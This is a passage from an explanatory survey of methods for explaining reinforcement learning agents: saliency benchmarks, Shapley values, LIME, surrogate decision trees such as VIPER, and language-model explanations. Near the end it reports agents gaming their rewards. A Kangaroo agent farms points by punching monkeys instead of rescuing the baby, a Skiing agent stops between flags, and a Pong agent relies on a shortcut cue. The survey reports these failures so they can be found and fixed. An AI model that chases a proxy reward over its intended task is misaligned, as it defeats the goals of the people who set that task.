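DeepSHAP did best overall, and it took only 0.234 seconds per Breakout frame. A second pair of measures is based on adding a little random noise to the pixels instead of masking them. In Breakout, noise on the pixels that integrated gradients marked as important changed the output by 1.81, while noise on the pixels it marked as unimportant changed it by 0.36. For SARFA, the changes were 1.23 and 0.99. The benchmark also measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were the most stable, while GradientSHAP was the least stable of the five in both games.

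The evidence is too weak to support Xiong and colleagues' conclusion that gradient methods are clearly more faithful. Some methods give negative scores, so the benchmark ranked pixels both by raw score and by absolute size and kept the better result. SARFA and blurring give only positive scores, so they could not benefit from this choice. Gradients also measure the effect of tiny changes, which is close to what the noise test rewards. In Breakout, SARFA and blurring were slightly better than integrated gradients at finding the important pixels.

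In the Pong columns, masking the pixels that a map marked as unimportant left the action unchanged only about 15% to 17% of the time. Pong has six actions, so a random choice would match about as often. Masking seems to have disrupted the agent regardless of which pixels it covered.

### Frames the agent has never seen

During training, the game generates every frame from an underlying state, such as the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks. Blurring the ball or placing a black rectangle in the middle of the wall creates a frame the game could not have produced, and nothing in training determined how the network should respond to it. If the output changes, a researcher cannot tell whether the cause was the loss of useful information or the impossible image. Huber and colleagues saw this effect in their agents, which sometimes gave a fully covered frame a higher value than the real one.

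This problem affects both the maps that rely on altered pixels and the tests that delete pixels, so a method and a test can agree because they share the same flaw. The problem is smaller in chess, because removing one piece still leaves a chess position.

One response is to alter the screen more gently. Blurring was an early attempt, and another method paints over an object in the background colour. Huber and colleagues recommend choosing alterations that suit the application and tuning the method to match, which leaves the choice to the researcher's judgement.

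Atrey and colleagues prefer to edit the game's state and have the game render the frame from the edited state, as Toybox does. The result is always a frame the game could have produced, but the edit may change more than the researcher intended. Moving the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. The approach requires a state that a program can edit, so it cannot be applied to images from a camera on a real road.

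The other response is to test methods where the right answer is known, as with the hint pixels on a small scale. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes using a version of the Atari console for this purpose. Engineers know exactly how the console works, so they can check an explanation against the real mechanism. A method that fails this test would be hard to trust on an agent, and even a successful one would still need testing on trained networks, whose mechanisms nobody designed.

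## Dividing a decision among numerical inputs

Many control agents receive a short list of numbers instead of screen images, such as a car's speed, the distance to an obstacle or the angle of a joint. An explanation usually gives each number a score for how far it pushed the agent's output up or down. Hickling and colleagues name LIME and SHAP as the two most common tools for calculating these scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For an agent, the inputs are the players, and the proceeds are the difference between its current output and its average output.

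### Shapley values for a speed controller

Suppose an agent sets a car's acceleration from three inputs: the car's speed, the distance to the car in front, and the slope of the road. The car is going fast uphill, close behind another car. The agent brakes, setting the acceleration to −3.0 m/s². Its average output is 0, so the difference to divide among the inputs is −3.0 m/s².

The calculation needs the agent's output for every combination of known and unknown inputs. These are invented values:

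| Known inputs | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Speed | −0.6 |
| Distance | −1.2 |
| Slope | +0.3 |
| Speed and distance | −3.6 |
| Speed and slope | −0.3 |
| Distance and slope | −0.9 |
| All three | −3.0 |

The effect of an input depends on what is already known. Revealing the distance first changes the output by −1.2. Revealing it after the speed changes the output from −0.6 to −3.6, or by −3.0, because a short gap matters more to a fast car. The Shapley value averages over all six orders:

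| Order of revealing | Speed | Distance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, distance, slope | −0.6 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| Speed, slope, distance | −0.6 | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| Distance, speed, slope | −2.4 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Distance, slope, speed | −2.1 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Slope, speed, distance | −0.6 | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| Slope, distance, speed | −2.1 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| **Average** | **−1.4** | **−2.0** | **+0.4** |

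The distance accounts for most of the braking, and the slope slightly reduces it. The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φ(i) = Σ over subsets C without i of [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |C| is the number in the subset C, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. For the distance, the sum is ⅓ × (−1.2) + ⅙ × (−3.0) + ⅙ × (−1.2) + ⅓ × (−2.7) = −2.0.

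A simpler method removes one input at a time from the full set. It gives −2.1 for speed, −2.7 for distance and +0.6 for slope, which add up to −4.2 instead of −3.0, because it counts the joint effect of speed and distance twice. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal credit, an input that never changes v gets no credit, and the credits for a weighted mix of two games are the same weighted mix of each game's credits.

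When an agent chooses among separate actions, averaging the numbers assigned to those actions is meaningless. If "left" is action 0, "straight on" is 1 and "right" is 2, the average of left and right is "straight on". Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, therefore divide the probability of the chosen action, rather than its number, among the inputs.

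### Sampling with LIME and KernelSHAP

A set of n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, so 3 inputs have 8 subsets and 20 inputs have about a million. The output for each subset is an average over many possible values of the unknown inputs. If each average uses 1,000 recorded states, a full calculation for one decision with 20 inputs takes about a billion runs of the network. In practice, programs estimate the credits from a sample.

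Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one situation. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the situation with some of the inputs switched off, and runs the network on each copy. It then chooses the coefficients of the linear model g to minimise the weighted error against the network f:

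Error = Σ over copies z of exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Copies close to the original situation x count for more, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Capping the number of inputs keeps the model readable, and its coefficients serve as the scores. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but about 10 minutes for a large image network. Even at 3 seconds, an agent that acts ten times a second would take 30 more actions before the explanation was ready. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random sampling also makes the scores uncertain.

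LIME's user chooses the weighting by judgement, and its scores generally differ from Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that one particular weighting makes the same kind of regression produce Shapley values:

Weight(C) = (n − 1) / [ (number of subsets of size |C|) × |C| × (n − |C|) ]

With ten inputs, a subset of one or nine inputs has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The credits must also add up to the difference between the current output and the average. This method, KernelSHAP, estimates all the credits together from a sample of subsets. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that its estimates for two decision trees were much more accurate than those from averaging over a sample of orders.

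Both methods start again for every decision. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which instead trains one network to estimate the agent's output for any subset of inputs and a second to output the credits directly. After training, an explanation takes a single pass through the second network. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, small enough to calculate the exact answer, the mean squared error fell below 0.01.

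They also tried versions with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the largest with at least 280 billion states. Training the second network took between 0.71 and 0.78 million updates, with no upward trend as the number of inputs grew. Nobody can calculate the exact credits at that size, so these runs show that training settles down but can't confirm that the credits are right. Credits also go out of date while an agent is still learning. In the small game, the error jumped as the agent improved if the credit network received only one or two updates per policy update, but it stayed fairly low with ten or more.

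### Filling in the missing input

A trained network needs a number for every input, so it cannot run on the distance alone if it also takes speed and slope. The program has to fill in values for the unknown inputs and average the resulting outputs. How it chooses those values can change the credit each input receives more than any sampling error.

*Marginal* Shapley values draw a missing input from its overall distribution, ignoring the known inputs. *Conditional* Shapley values draw it only from situations in which the known inputs have their current values. *Causal* Shapley values draw it from the distribution it would have if somebody set the known inputs to their current values, which requires a model of which inputs affect which. All three give the same credits if the inputs are independent.

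For example, a car's controller might read a rain sensor and a wheel-slip sensor. Both readings are scaled so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Their correlation is 0.8, so when one sensor reads 1, the other reads 0.8 on average. Rain causes wheel slip, not the other way round. The controller reduces the car's speed by rain + 2 × slip, in km/h. If rain reads 2 and slip reads 1, the reduction is 4 km/h.

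| Version | Output with only rain known | Output with only slip known | Credit for rain | Credit for slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional | 5.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Causal | 5.2 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

The marginal version sets the unknown sensor to its average of 0. In the conditional version, a rain reading of 2 implies a slip of 1.6, so the output with only rain known is 2 + 2 × 1.6 = 5.2. A slip reading of 1 implies rain of 0.8, so the output with only slip known is 2.8. The credit for rain is the average of its effect when revealed first and when revealed second, or ½ × 5.2 + ½ × (4 − 2.8) = 3.2. In the causal version, rain still affects slip, but making the wheels slip doesn't change the weather, so rain stays at its average and the output with only slip known is 2.

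The difference is starker if the controller ignores the rain sensor and reduces the speed by 2 × slip, which makes the total 2. The marginal version gives rain 0, but the conditional version gives it 1.6, even though changing the rain reading would have no effect on the network. The causal version also gives rain 1.6, because rain affects the speed indirectly through slip. If a shared electrical fault had produced the correlation instead, the causal version would give rain 0. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) derive these patterns in *Causal Shapley Values* for a model that ignores one of its two inputs.

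Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version because dropping an input is an intervention on the network and should not change the other inputs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds that with two inputs, the conditional credits are the average of the credits obtained by assuming that the first input causes the second and those obtained by assuming the reverse. He concludes that the conditional version wrongly treats correlation as causation.

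The marginal version also has a fault. It can combine values that never occur together, as in Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. The blacked-out Atari frames had the same problem. Rozenfeld regards this problem as a practical difficulty that better data or models can reduce. Beechey and colleagues consider it serious enough to prefer the conditional version, and add that neural networks rarely ignore an input completely.

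Heskes and colleagues object that marginal credits miss root causes. They trained a model to predict bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., and compared a day in October with one in December. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 hires. The marginal version explained both predictions in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. The causal version also credited the season, since 13 °C is cool for October there and warm for December. Using the causal version requires at least a rough causal order of the inputs and a judgement about whether correlated inputs affect each other or share a hidden cause. The conditional and causal versions can take much longer to compute than the marginal version.

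The dispute is partly about what the explanation is for. An engineer looking for a fault in a network should use the marginal version, because it never credits an input that the network does not use. Someone who wants to know what in the environment led to a decision needs the causal version, whose credits are only as good as the causal model. The conditional version measures how informative an input is about the agent's output, which is easy to confuse with what the other two versions measure. The SHAP software generally fills in missing inputs as if they were independent, so the SHAP scores published for agents, including those that dock ships, fly drones and move levers, are usually marginal.

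### The action, the predicted return or the performance

An agent's action, its predicted return and its actual performance can each be divided among its inputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek showed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that an input's credit can differ across the three, and their 2025 extension treats them as separate targets.

The main example is a car that follows road signs to its destination. Each sign has an arrow and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each move costs 1 point, arriving earns 10, and there is no discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the episode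 with −1.

| What is divided | First junction: arrow, distance | Second junction: arrow, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25, +0.25 | +0.25, +0.25 |
| Predicted return | −0.25, −0.25 | +0.25, +0.25 |
| Actual performance | 0, 0 | +2.5, +2.5 |

To explain the action, the calculation starts with a car that cannot see the sign, which turns right with probability 0.5, the average over the two junctions. Seeing the sign at the first junction raises this probability to 1, and the calculation assigns half of the increase to the arrow and half to the distance. The distance receives a share even though the car only follows arrows, because the calculation is conditional and "10 miles" is enough to identify the junction.

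For the prediction, someone who cannot see the sign expects the average return of 8.5. The first sign lowers this expectation to 8, so both of its parts get negative credit. They get it because they show that the car was at the junction farther from the destination, not because they made the car do worse.

The program calculates the performance credits by hiding inputs from the agent in the state under study, letting it act on the rest, and measuring the return. The agent sees every input in all other states. At the first junction, hiding the sign may change which way the car turns but not the return, so the credits are 0. At the second, a car that can't see the sign turns left or right at random and earns ½ × 9 + ½ × (−1) = 4 on average. The two parts of the sign share the credit for the other 5 points.

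Several earlier studies applied SHAP to the value function, which predicts the return, and offered the result as an explanation of the agent. This can go wrong in noughts and crosses. If both players play perfectly, every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always 0 and every square gets zero credit, even in a position where the agent loses unless it blocks a line. In that position, the performance credits are highest for the opponent's two marks in the line.

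Performance credits can also show that partial information makes an agent perform worse. In one grid, the best move is east from the first square and north from the others. On the second square, knowing only the vertical coordinate makes the agent more likely to go east by mistake, so that coordinate gets negative credit. Beechey and colleagues also calculated global credits by hiding an input in every state. The horizontal coordinate contributed 1.43 points of return and the vertical coordinate contributed 0.64.

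### One moment in time, and not a cause

Critics object that a Shapley value describes a single time step, while an agent acts in sequence. Performance credits partly address this objection because they include an action's consequences through the end of the episode. The global version addresses it more fully, but neither identifies which earlier actions led to the agent's current situation.

Averaging the credits over many time steps does not solve this either. Beechey and colleagues proved that, with their conditional method, each input's average credit for an action is exactly zero over the states the agent visits, because the credits measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, which cancel out. The same is true of credits for the predicted return, but not of performance credits.

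The other objection is that credits are not causes, and Beechey and colleagues agree that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms. *Null importance* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether an input has any causal effect. It defines an input as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. Marginal credits come from interventions of this kind on the network's inputs, so they reflect causal effects on its output, but they reduce those effects to one number per input. For example, Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. When the output is 1, each switch gets a credit of ¼, but these credits do not show that fixing only one switch leaves the average output unchanged.

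People who see how much credit each input receives will usually come up with their own explanation of why, and it may be wrong. In a 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained at length why a simulated taxi's vertical coordinate mattered more to its performance than its horizontal one. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. Their original explanation had sounded reasonable because it concentrated on a few of the input combinations that the Shapley value averages over.

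Beechey and Şimşek recommend treating such an explanation as a hypothesis and testing it. In Minesweeper, some unopened squares that hid mines had negative performance credits, possibly because seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To test this, they calculated each square's credit for the action of opening that square, and the unopened squares had positive credits. This supports the hypothesis, but the test was not independent, because it also used Shapley values. They have not tested whether such credits help people understand an agent, and they call for user studies.

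### Credit within a team of agents

Shapley values can also divide a team's return among its members, which is closer to their original purpose. A member's size or activity may not reflect its contribution. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so each party gets one third of the credit.

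Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez applied this idea to cooperating agents in simulated games. The number of possible teams doubles with each added agent, so they estimated each agent's contribution from a sample of teams with and without it. The method also requires choosing what an absent agent does, such as standing still or moving at random. This choice affects the credits much as the choice of replacement for a missing input does. They concluded that the method estimates how much each agent contributes in general but cannot explain a particular episode or justify a particular action.

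## Replacing the network with rules a person can read

Saliency maps and Shapley values help explain the network's decisions, but the network still chooses the actions. A surrogate policy, usually a decision tree, imitates the network and can even replace it. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the ball above the paddle?", and each route through the tests ends in an action. Training data is easy to generate because the network can output an action for any state.

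### Why copying recorded games fails

The obvious approach is to record the network at work and fit a tree to the recording, but the tree then has no examples of states the network avoids. Suppose a network keeps a simulated car within 20 cm of the middle of its lane, using steering corrections of 1° or less. The fitted tree agrees with the network in 99% of the recorded states, so an engineer lets it drive. Sooner or later, one of the tree's rare mistakes leaves the car 60 cm from the middle. The network would steer back by 8°, but the tree steers by only 1°, and the car runs off the road.

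Small error rates therefore grow over an episode. If the tree has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every action wrong after that, it has a 63% chance of making a mistake within 100 steps, and an average of 37 of its 100 actions are wrong. Its fidelity is 99% when measured on the network's drives and 63% on its own drives.

DAGGER ("dataset aggregation"), an imitation algorithm from 2011, lets the copy drive and records what the network would have done in each state the copy reaches. The state 60 cm from the middle then enters the training data with its 8° correction. The method requires a simulator or another setting where a bad tree can do no harm.

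### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended DAGGER to take account of how much each mistake costs. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. The network plays a few games, and the program stores each state with the network's action.
2. The program draws a training set from the stored states, picking costly states more often, and fits a tree to it. The fitting procedure looks for the input and threshold that best separate the actions, then splits each part again.
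3. The tree plays a few games, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state.
4. The program adds these states to the earlier ones and returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that did best in validation.

The weight in step 2 is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state. In the five-square game at γ = 0.9, squares 2, 3 and 4 have weights of 7.1, 1.71 and 1.9. If the three squares occur equally often in the stored data, about two thirds of the training set comes from square 2. For a policy network such as PPO's, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q-value. The gap then measures how much more likely the network is to choose its most probable action than its least probable one, which may differ from how much a mistake would reduce the return.

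Bastani and colleagues also constructed a corridor in which the tree that copies the network with the fewest mistakes earns less reward than one that makes more. In an example with numbers filled in, the network walks eight squares left and then steps down to a reward of 30, while a reward of 29.5 lies nine squares to the right. A tree that always goes left agrees with the network in nine of the ten states it visits, but it misses the step down and earns nothing. A tree that always goes right agrees in one state out of ten and earns 29.5.

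For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the decision tree positions and speeds instead of the screen. After 80 rounds of ten games, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (a node is a test or a final action) that won every game 21–0, as the network did. The smallest DAGGER tree with a perfect score had 7,967 nodes. To average one point less, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459.

The researchers behind VIPER wanted a tree mainly because it is much easier to prove things about a tree than about a network. In a simplified Pong with a wall for an opponent, VIPER's 31-node tree scored the maximum in every test game. Using a theorem-proving program, the researchers nevertheless found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and misses the ball. They added one condition at the top of the tree and then used the program to prove that the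 tree never loses.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. A more fundamental problem is that sometimes no tree of reasonable size can imitate the network well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that extracted trees perform poorly in such cases, and proposes learning a tree policy directly with the help of neural networks. This tree is an intrinsic explanation because it is the policy itself, not a copy of a network.

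### From pixels to named objects

A decision tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels is hard for a person to interpret, so explaining an agent that plays from the screen requires first converting the pixels into features people can recognise. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into shapes and recorded each shape's position and velocity. They then trained decision trees on these features to predict the actions of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, in 13 games.

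In games that all ran under nearly the same conditions, the trees matched the network's action about 90% of the time on average, from 74% in Boxing to 99% in Kung Fu Master. When the researchers varied the play by making the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average fell to 82% and Seaquest dropped from 93% to 66%. Like the 99% in the lane example, the 90% comes from games the network played. The researchers did not let the trees play, so it doesn't show what score a tree would reach.

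The choice of inputs also affects the size of the tree. "Move up if the ball is above the paddle" takes a single test if the tree receives the difference between the two heights. If it receives the heights separately, it can compare each one only with a fixed number, so it needs many tests to approximate the same rule.

### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that must base every decision on named objects and the relations between them. The agent first lists the objects in the frame with their positions, sizes and colours, then calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to play from these numbers using PPO, and VIPER converts it into a decision tree. Without the relations, the trees did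 worse in six of nine Atari games.

In Pong, the agent scored 17.2 on average, slightly more than a PPO agent that played from pixels (16.4). But when the researchers traced the path through its tree that led to one of its moves, they found that the deciding test compared the heights of the two paddles and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

The explanation is that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the Atari screen, so the paddle is a more reliable indicator of the ball's height. An agent that copies the opponent's height therefore almost always ends up in front of the ball.

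To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play. A person watching the ball would hardly be affected. The tree-based agent and the PPO agent that played from pixels both fell to the level of random play, and several DQN agents showed similar drops. Saliency maps of the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible strategy. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they did not show that the agents could not play without it.

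Making the opponent invisible also creates a screen that the pixel agents never saw in training, so some of their collapse may be due to unfamiliarity. The researchers therefore tested a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and they cite both versions as evidence against trusting the maps. The tree belonged to a separate agent and was not a copy of the pixel agents. The researchers got the idea for the test from it, but their evidence about the pixel agents came from the altered game.

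To fix the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It scored 17.5 and could now play with the opponent hidden.

The trees exposed a different fault in the Kangaroo agent. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby, but the agent stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys because that earned more points. With an extra reward for progress towards the baby, it learned to complete the level. Named objects made this reward easy to write, but rewards written this way can still fail. In Skiing, an agent given a reward based on its distance to the flags learned to stop between them.

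All of this depends on a good list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues read theirs from the game's memory, and they point out that the list cannot describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Formulas, regions, programs and logic

An ordinary decision tree has a fixed action at each leaf, so it needs many leaves to imitate smooth steering. A linear model tree has a small linear formula at each leaf, and researchers have used such trees to explain an agent that docks ships. Other variants need fewer tests but are harder to read. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) reviews two of them. Oblique trees test weighted combinations of inputs. Soft trees blend the results of every route, so no single route accounts for the action. *MoËT* (2019) trains several trees and a gate that sets how much weight each one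 gets in each region of the state space. Where the gate blends two trees, a reader has to follow both.

Instead of a tree, Deproost and colleagues divide the states into regions, each with its own linear formula. The algorithm starts with one formula for all states, fits it to the network's actions, and uses the network's critic to estimate the value of the actions the formula would take. It then groups the lowest-valued states into clusters, gives each cluster a new formula, and repeats. Each state belongs to the region with the nearest centre.

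The formulas are easiest to read in the mountain car task, where a weak car in a valley must rock backwards and forwards to get up the right-hand hill. One run found three regions. In the middle one, with x as the position and v as the velocity, the formula is:

Force = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

At the centre of the region (x = −0.573), a stationary car gets a force of −0.51 and moves left, away from the goal. If it is moving right at 0.03, the force is +0.69. The car therefore backs up the left-hand hill, then accelerates on the way down. In the region nearest the goal, the formula gives full force to the right.

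Using the critic to place regions greatly reduced the number needed. In a lunar landing task, 56 formulas scored 155, compared with the network's 162. A version that placed regions at random scored 161 but needed 152 formulas. One weakness of the selection rule is that a low value can mean either that the formula chose badly or that the situation was already hopeless. VIPER separates these cases better by using the gap in value between actions.

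Programs can express things that a simple tree cannot, such as a loop or a fixed sequence of moves. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs in Karel, a teaching language for controlling a robot on a grid, with commands such as "while the way ahead is clear, move". The model matched or beat an earlier program-search method on five of six tasks. It tried at most 63 programs per task, while the earlier method tried between 295 and 30,278. The programs solve the task directly rather than copying a network. Krishnan and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand them.

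Logic rules are closer to how a person would state a driving policy. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) explained a DQN agent that drives through a junction with other traffic. They defined conditions such as "a vehicle is closer than this distance" and "a vehicle is crossing", and a program searched for the shortest set of rules using them that reproduced the agent's recorded actions. According to the rules it found, the agent sets its speed mainly by its distance from crossing vehicles and accelerates only when none is in the way.

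Veronese and colleagues measure the fit separately for each action:

Activation rate = (times the agent took the action and the rules predicted it) / (times the agent took the action)

Scoring the rules separately for each action the agent took can show that they predict braking well but acceleration poorly, which an overall percentage would hide. However, a rule that predicted acceleration in every state would score 100% for that action, so a reader also needs to know how often the rules predict an action the agent did not take.

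### Text written from extracted rules

A list of tests is still hard for someone with no technical background to follow. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used DAGGER to fit a decision tree to an agent, extracted the current state's path through the tree, and had a language model put that path into plain English.

The main test was a simulated rescue in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The engineer may explore every room first or clear rubble as soon as it appears, and in some states both strategies lead to the same move. GPT-4 tended to interpret the engineer's behaviour as clearing rubble. In 20 ambiguous states where the agents were exploring, it identified the strategy 90% of the time when given the path through the decision tree, but never when given only examples of past behaviour.

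Twenty-nine participants then predicted the agent's next move. Their odds of being right were about four times higher with these explanations than with none, and 18 times higher than with a fixed template that spelled out the route. The odds did not differ significantly from those with explanations by a human expert. Participants could not reliably spot false statements, and they liked the text based on past behaviour about as much as these explanations, although it helped them less. Zhang and colleagues used hand-written agents so that they would know the true strategy, which leaves open how well the method works on trained networks.

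Readers may miss false statements in an explanation, so explanations need another check. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) convert the text back into rules and test the rules. Their program labels each input as low or high, or on a finer scale, and finds the combinations that often accompany each action. A template turns these into sentences such as "I do this when interference is low and signal strength is high". They use a language model only to interpret the user's question. When they had three language models write the sentences instead, the results left out some of the information.

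The first check counts contradictions, where the same condition appears under two different actions. The second measures how often the rules choose the network's action. The third uses the rules to control the agent in its environment. On cart-pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the rules matched the network 73% of the time but earned only 17% of the highest score. A reader who relied on the text could therefore predict most single moves but would misunderstand how to keep the pole up. These checks depend on the template, because free prose from a language model can't be mechanically converted back into rules in the same way.

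### Fidelity, score and size together

| System and task | Agreement with network | Score of copy | Score of network | Size of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, cart-pole | Not reported | 200 | 200 | 3 nodes |
| VIPER, Atari Pong | Not reported | 21 | 21 | 769 nodes |
| VIPER, half-cheetah (a running robot) | Not reported | 4,014 | 4,189 | 9,757 nodes |
| Trees from coloured shapes, 13 Atari games | About 90% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
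| Linear regions, mountain car | Not reported | 91 | 94 | 6 regions |
| Linear regions, two-legged walker | Not reported | 226 | 313 | 117 regions |
| Rules from text, cart-pole | 73% | 17% of highest | Not reported | 14 conditions |
| Rules from text, mountain car | 94% | Goal in 63% of the time limit | Not reported | 19 conditions |

Only Terra and colleagues report the copy's agreement with the network, its score and its size, and their results show why all three matter. In mountain car, rules with two levels per input agreed with the network 88% of the time and used 70% of the time limit on average. Rules with six levels agreed more often, 91% of the time, but performed worse, using 82% of the limit.

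By contrast, a perfect score for VIPER shows that the tree is good at the game, but the tree may still play differently from the network, particularly in states where mistakes do little harm, because VIPER gives those states little weight. This difference matters a great deal to someone who wants the tree to explain the network, though hardly at all to an engineer who plans to use the tree instead.

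### How large a tree can a person follow?

Most of the studies in the table describe their copies as interpretable, but none tested how large a copy can get before people can no longer follow it. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a user study that found significant differences in interpretability between a tree, a rule list and a neural network. That study compared different kinds of model, so it does not show when a tree becomes too big. Sieusahai and Guzdial say it is uncertain whether people could use their trees in practice.

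Size gives a rough idea of how readable a set of rules is. Each leaf, or end point, of a tree is one rule, and a tree whose tests all have two outcomes has one more leaf than it has tests. VIPER's cart-pole tree has two rules, which anyone can take in at a glance. The 31-node tree for simplified Pong has 16. Bastani and colleagues found and repaired its fault by hand, but only after a program had shown them where it failed. The Atari Pong tree has 385 rules and the half-cheetah tree has 4,879, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Regions can be just as hard to read. The walker has 24 inputs and four motors, so its 117 regions contain about 11,700 coefficients.

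A person cannot follow the whole policy in the Atari Pong tree, but the tree is at most 16 tests deep, so they can check why it made one move. In practice, a large tree explains individual decisions. Delfosse and colleagues found the paddle shortcut this way, by reading one route. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) deliberately explains only what the agent is likely to do from its current state. It builds a small tree of those actions, and the user sets the maximum size and the fidelity required.

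### The same actions for different reasons

A copy can match the network's actions without computing them the same way. The simplified Pong tree and its network both had perfect scores, but the network did not fail from the starting position that made the tree fail. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network would have reported a fault that the network did not have.

A tree can also agree closely with the network by using a cue that merely accompanies the network's choices. In the Breakout tree that Sieusahai and Guzdial show, the first three levels of tests all concern the paddle, and one pattern is to keep moving left if the paddle is already moving left. They consider this intuitive, but the paddle's velocity also reveals the network's previous action, and an agent that makes many decisions per second often repeats itself. A tree could score well by predicting that the network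 will repeat its previous action, even if the network was responding to the ball.

They tested whether the surrogate and the network chose actions for the same reasons. For each of 200 states per game, they used Shapley values to find the objects that most influenced the surrogate's choice of action. The surrogate in this test was an ensemble of 100 trees. They replaced those objects' positions and velocities with values from other states, and kept the version that most reduced the surrogate's confidence in its original action. When given the altered state, the network changed its action 72% of the time on average, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man.

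This is good evidence only if the network normally ignores such changes, and Sieusahai and Guzdial report no comparison with objects that the surrogate treated as unimportant. A network may change its action after almost any large alteration to its input, as the Pong agents did in XRL-Bench when the benchmark masked supposedly unimportant pixels. If swapping unimportant objects also changed the action 70% of the time, the 72% would not be evidence that the surrogate and the network choose actions for the same reasons.

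## Comparing the rewards the agent expects from each action

A surrogate policy can match an agent's actions without computing them in the same way. A DQN's Q-values partly explain its choices, but each Q-value is a single total of the future reward the agent expects. If firing a lander's engine has a Q-value of 36 and doing nothing has −44, the agent expects more reward from firing, but the two totals do not show whether the difference comes from fuel, speed or the risk of a crash. Researchers have therefore split the total by type of reward, by time, and by the states the agent expects to visit.

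### Splitting the reward into named parts

Many reward functions are already sums. In Lunar Lander, a standard test task, the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad. It loses points for crashing and for using fuel, gains points for landing safely, and earns small *shaping rewards* that guide it towards the pad during training. The environment normally adds these together and gives the agent only the total.

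Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, kept the parts separate. Their network outputs one Q-value per action for each part c, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(state, action) = Σ over parts c of Qc(state, action)

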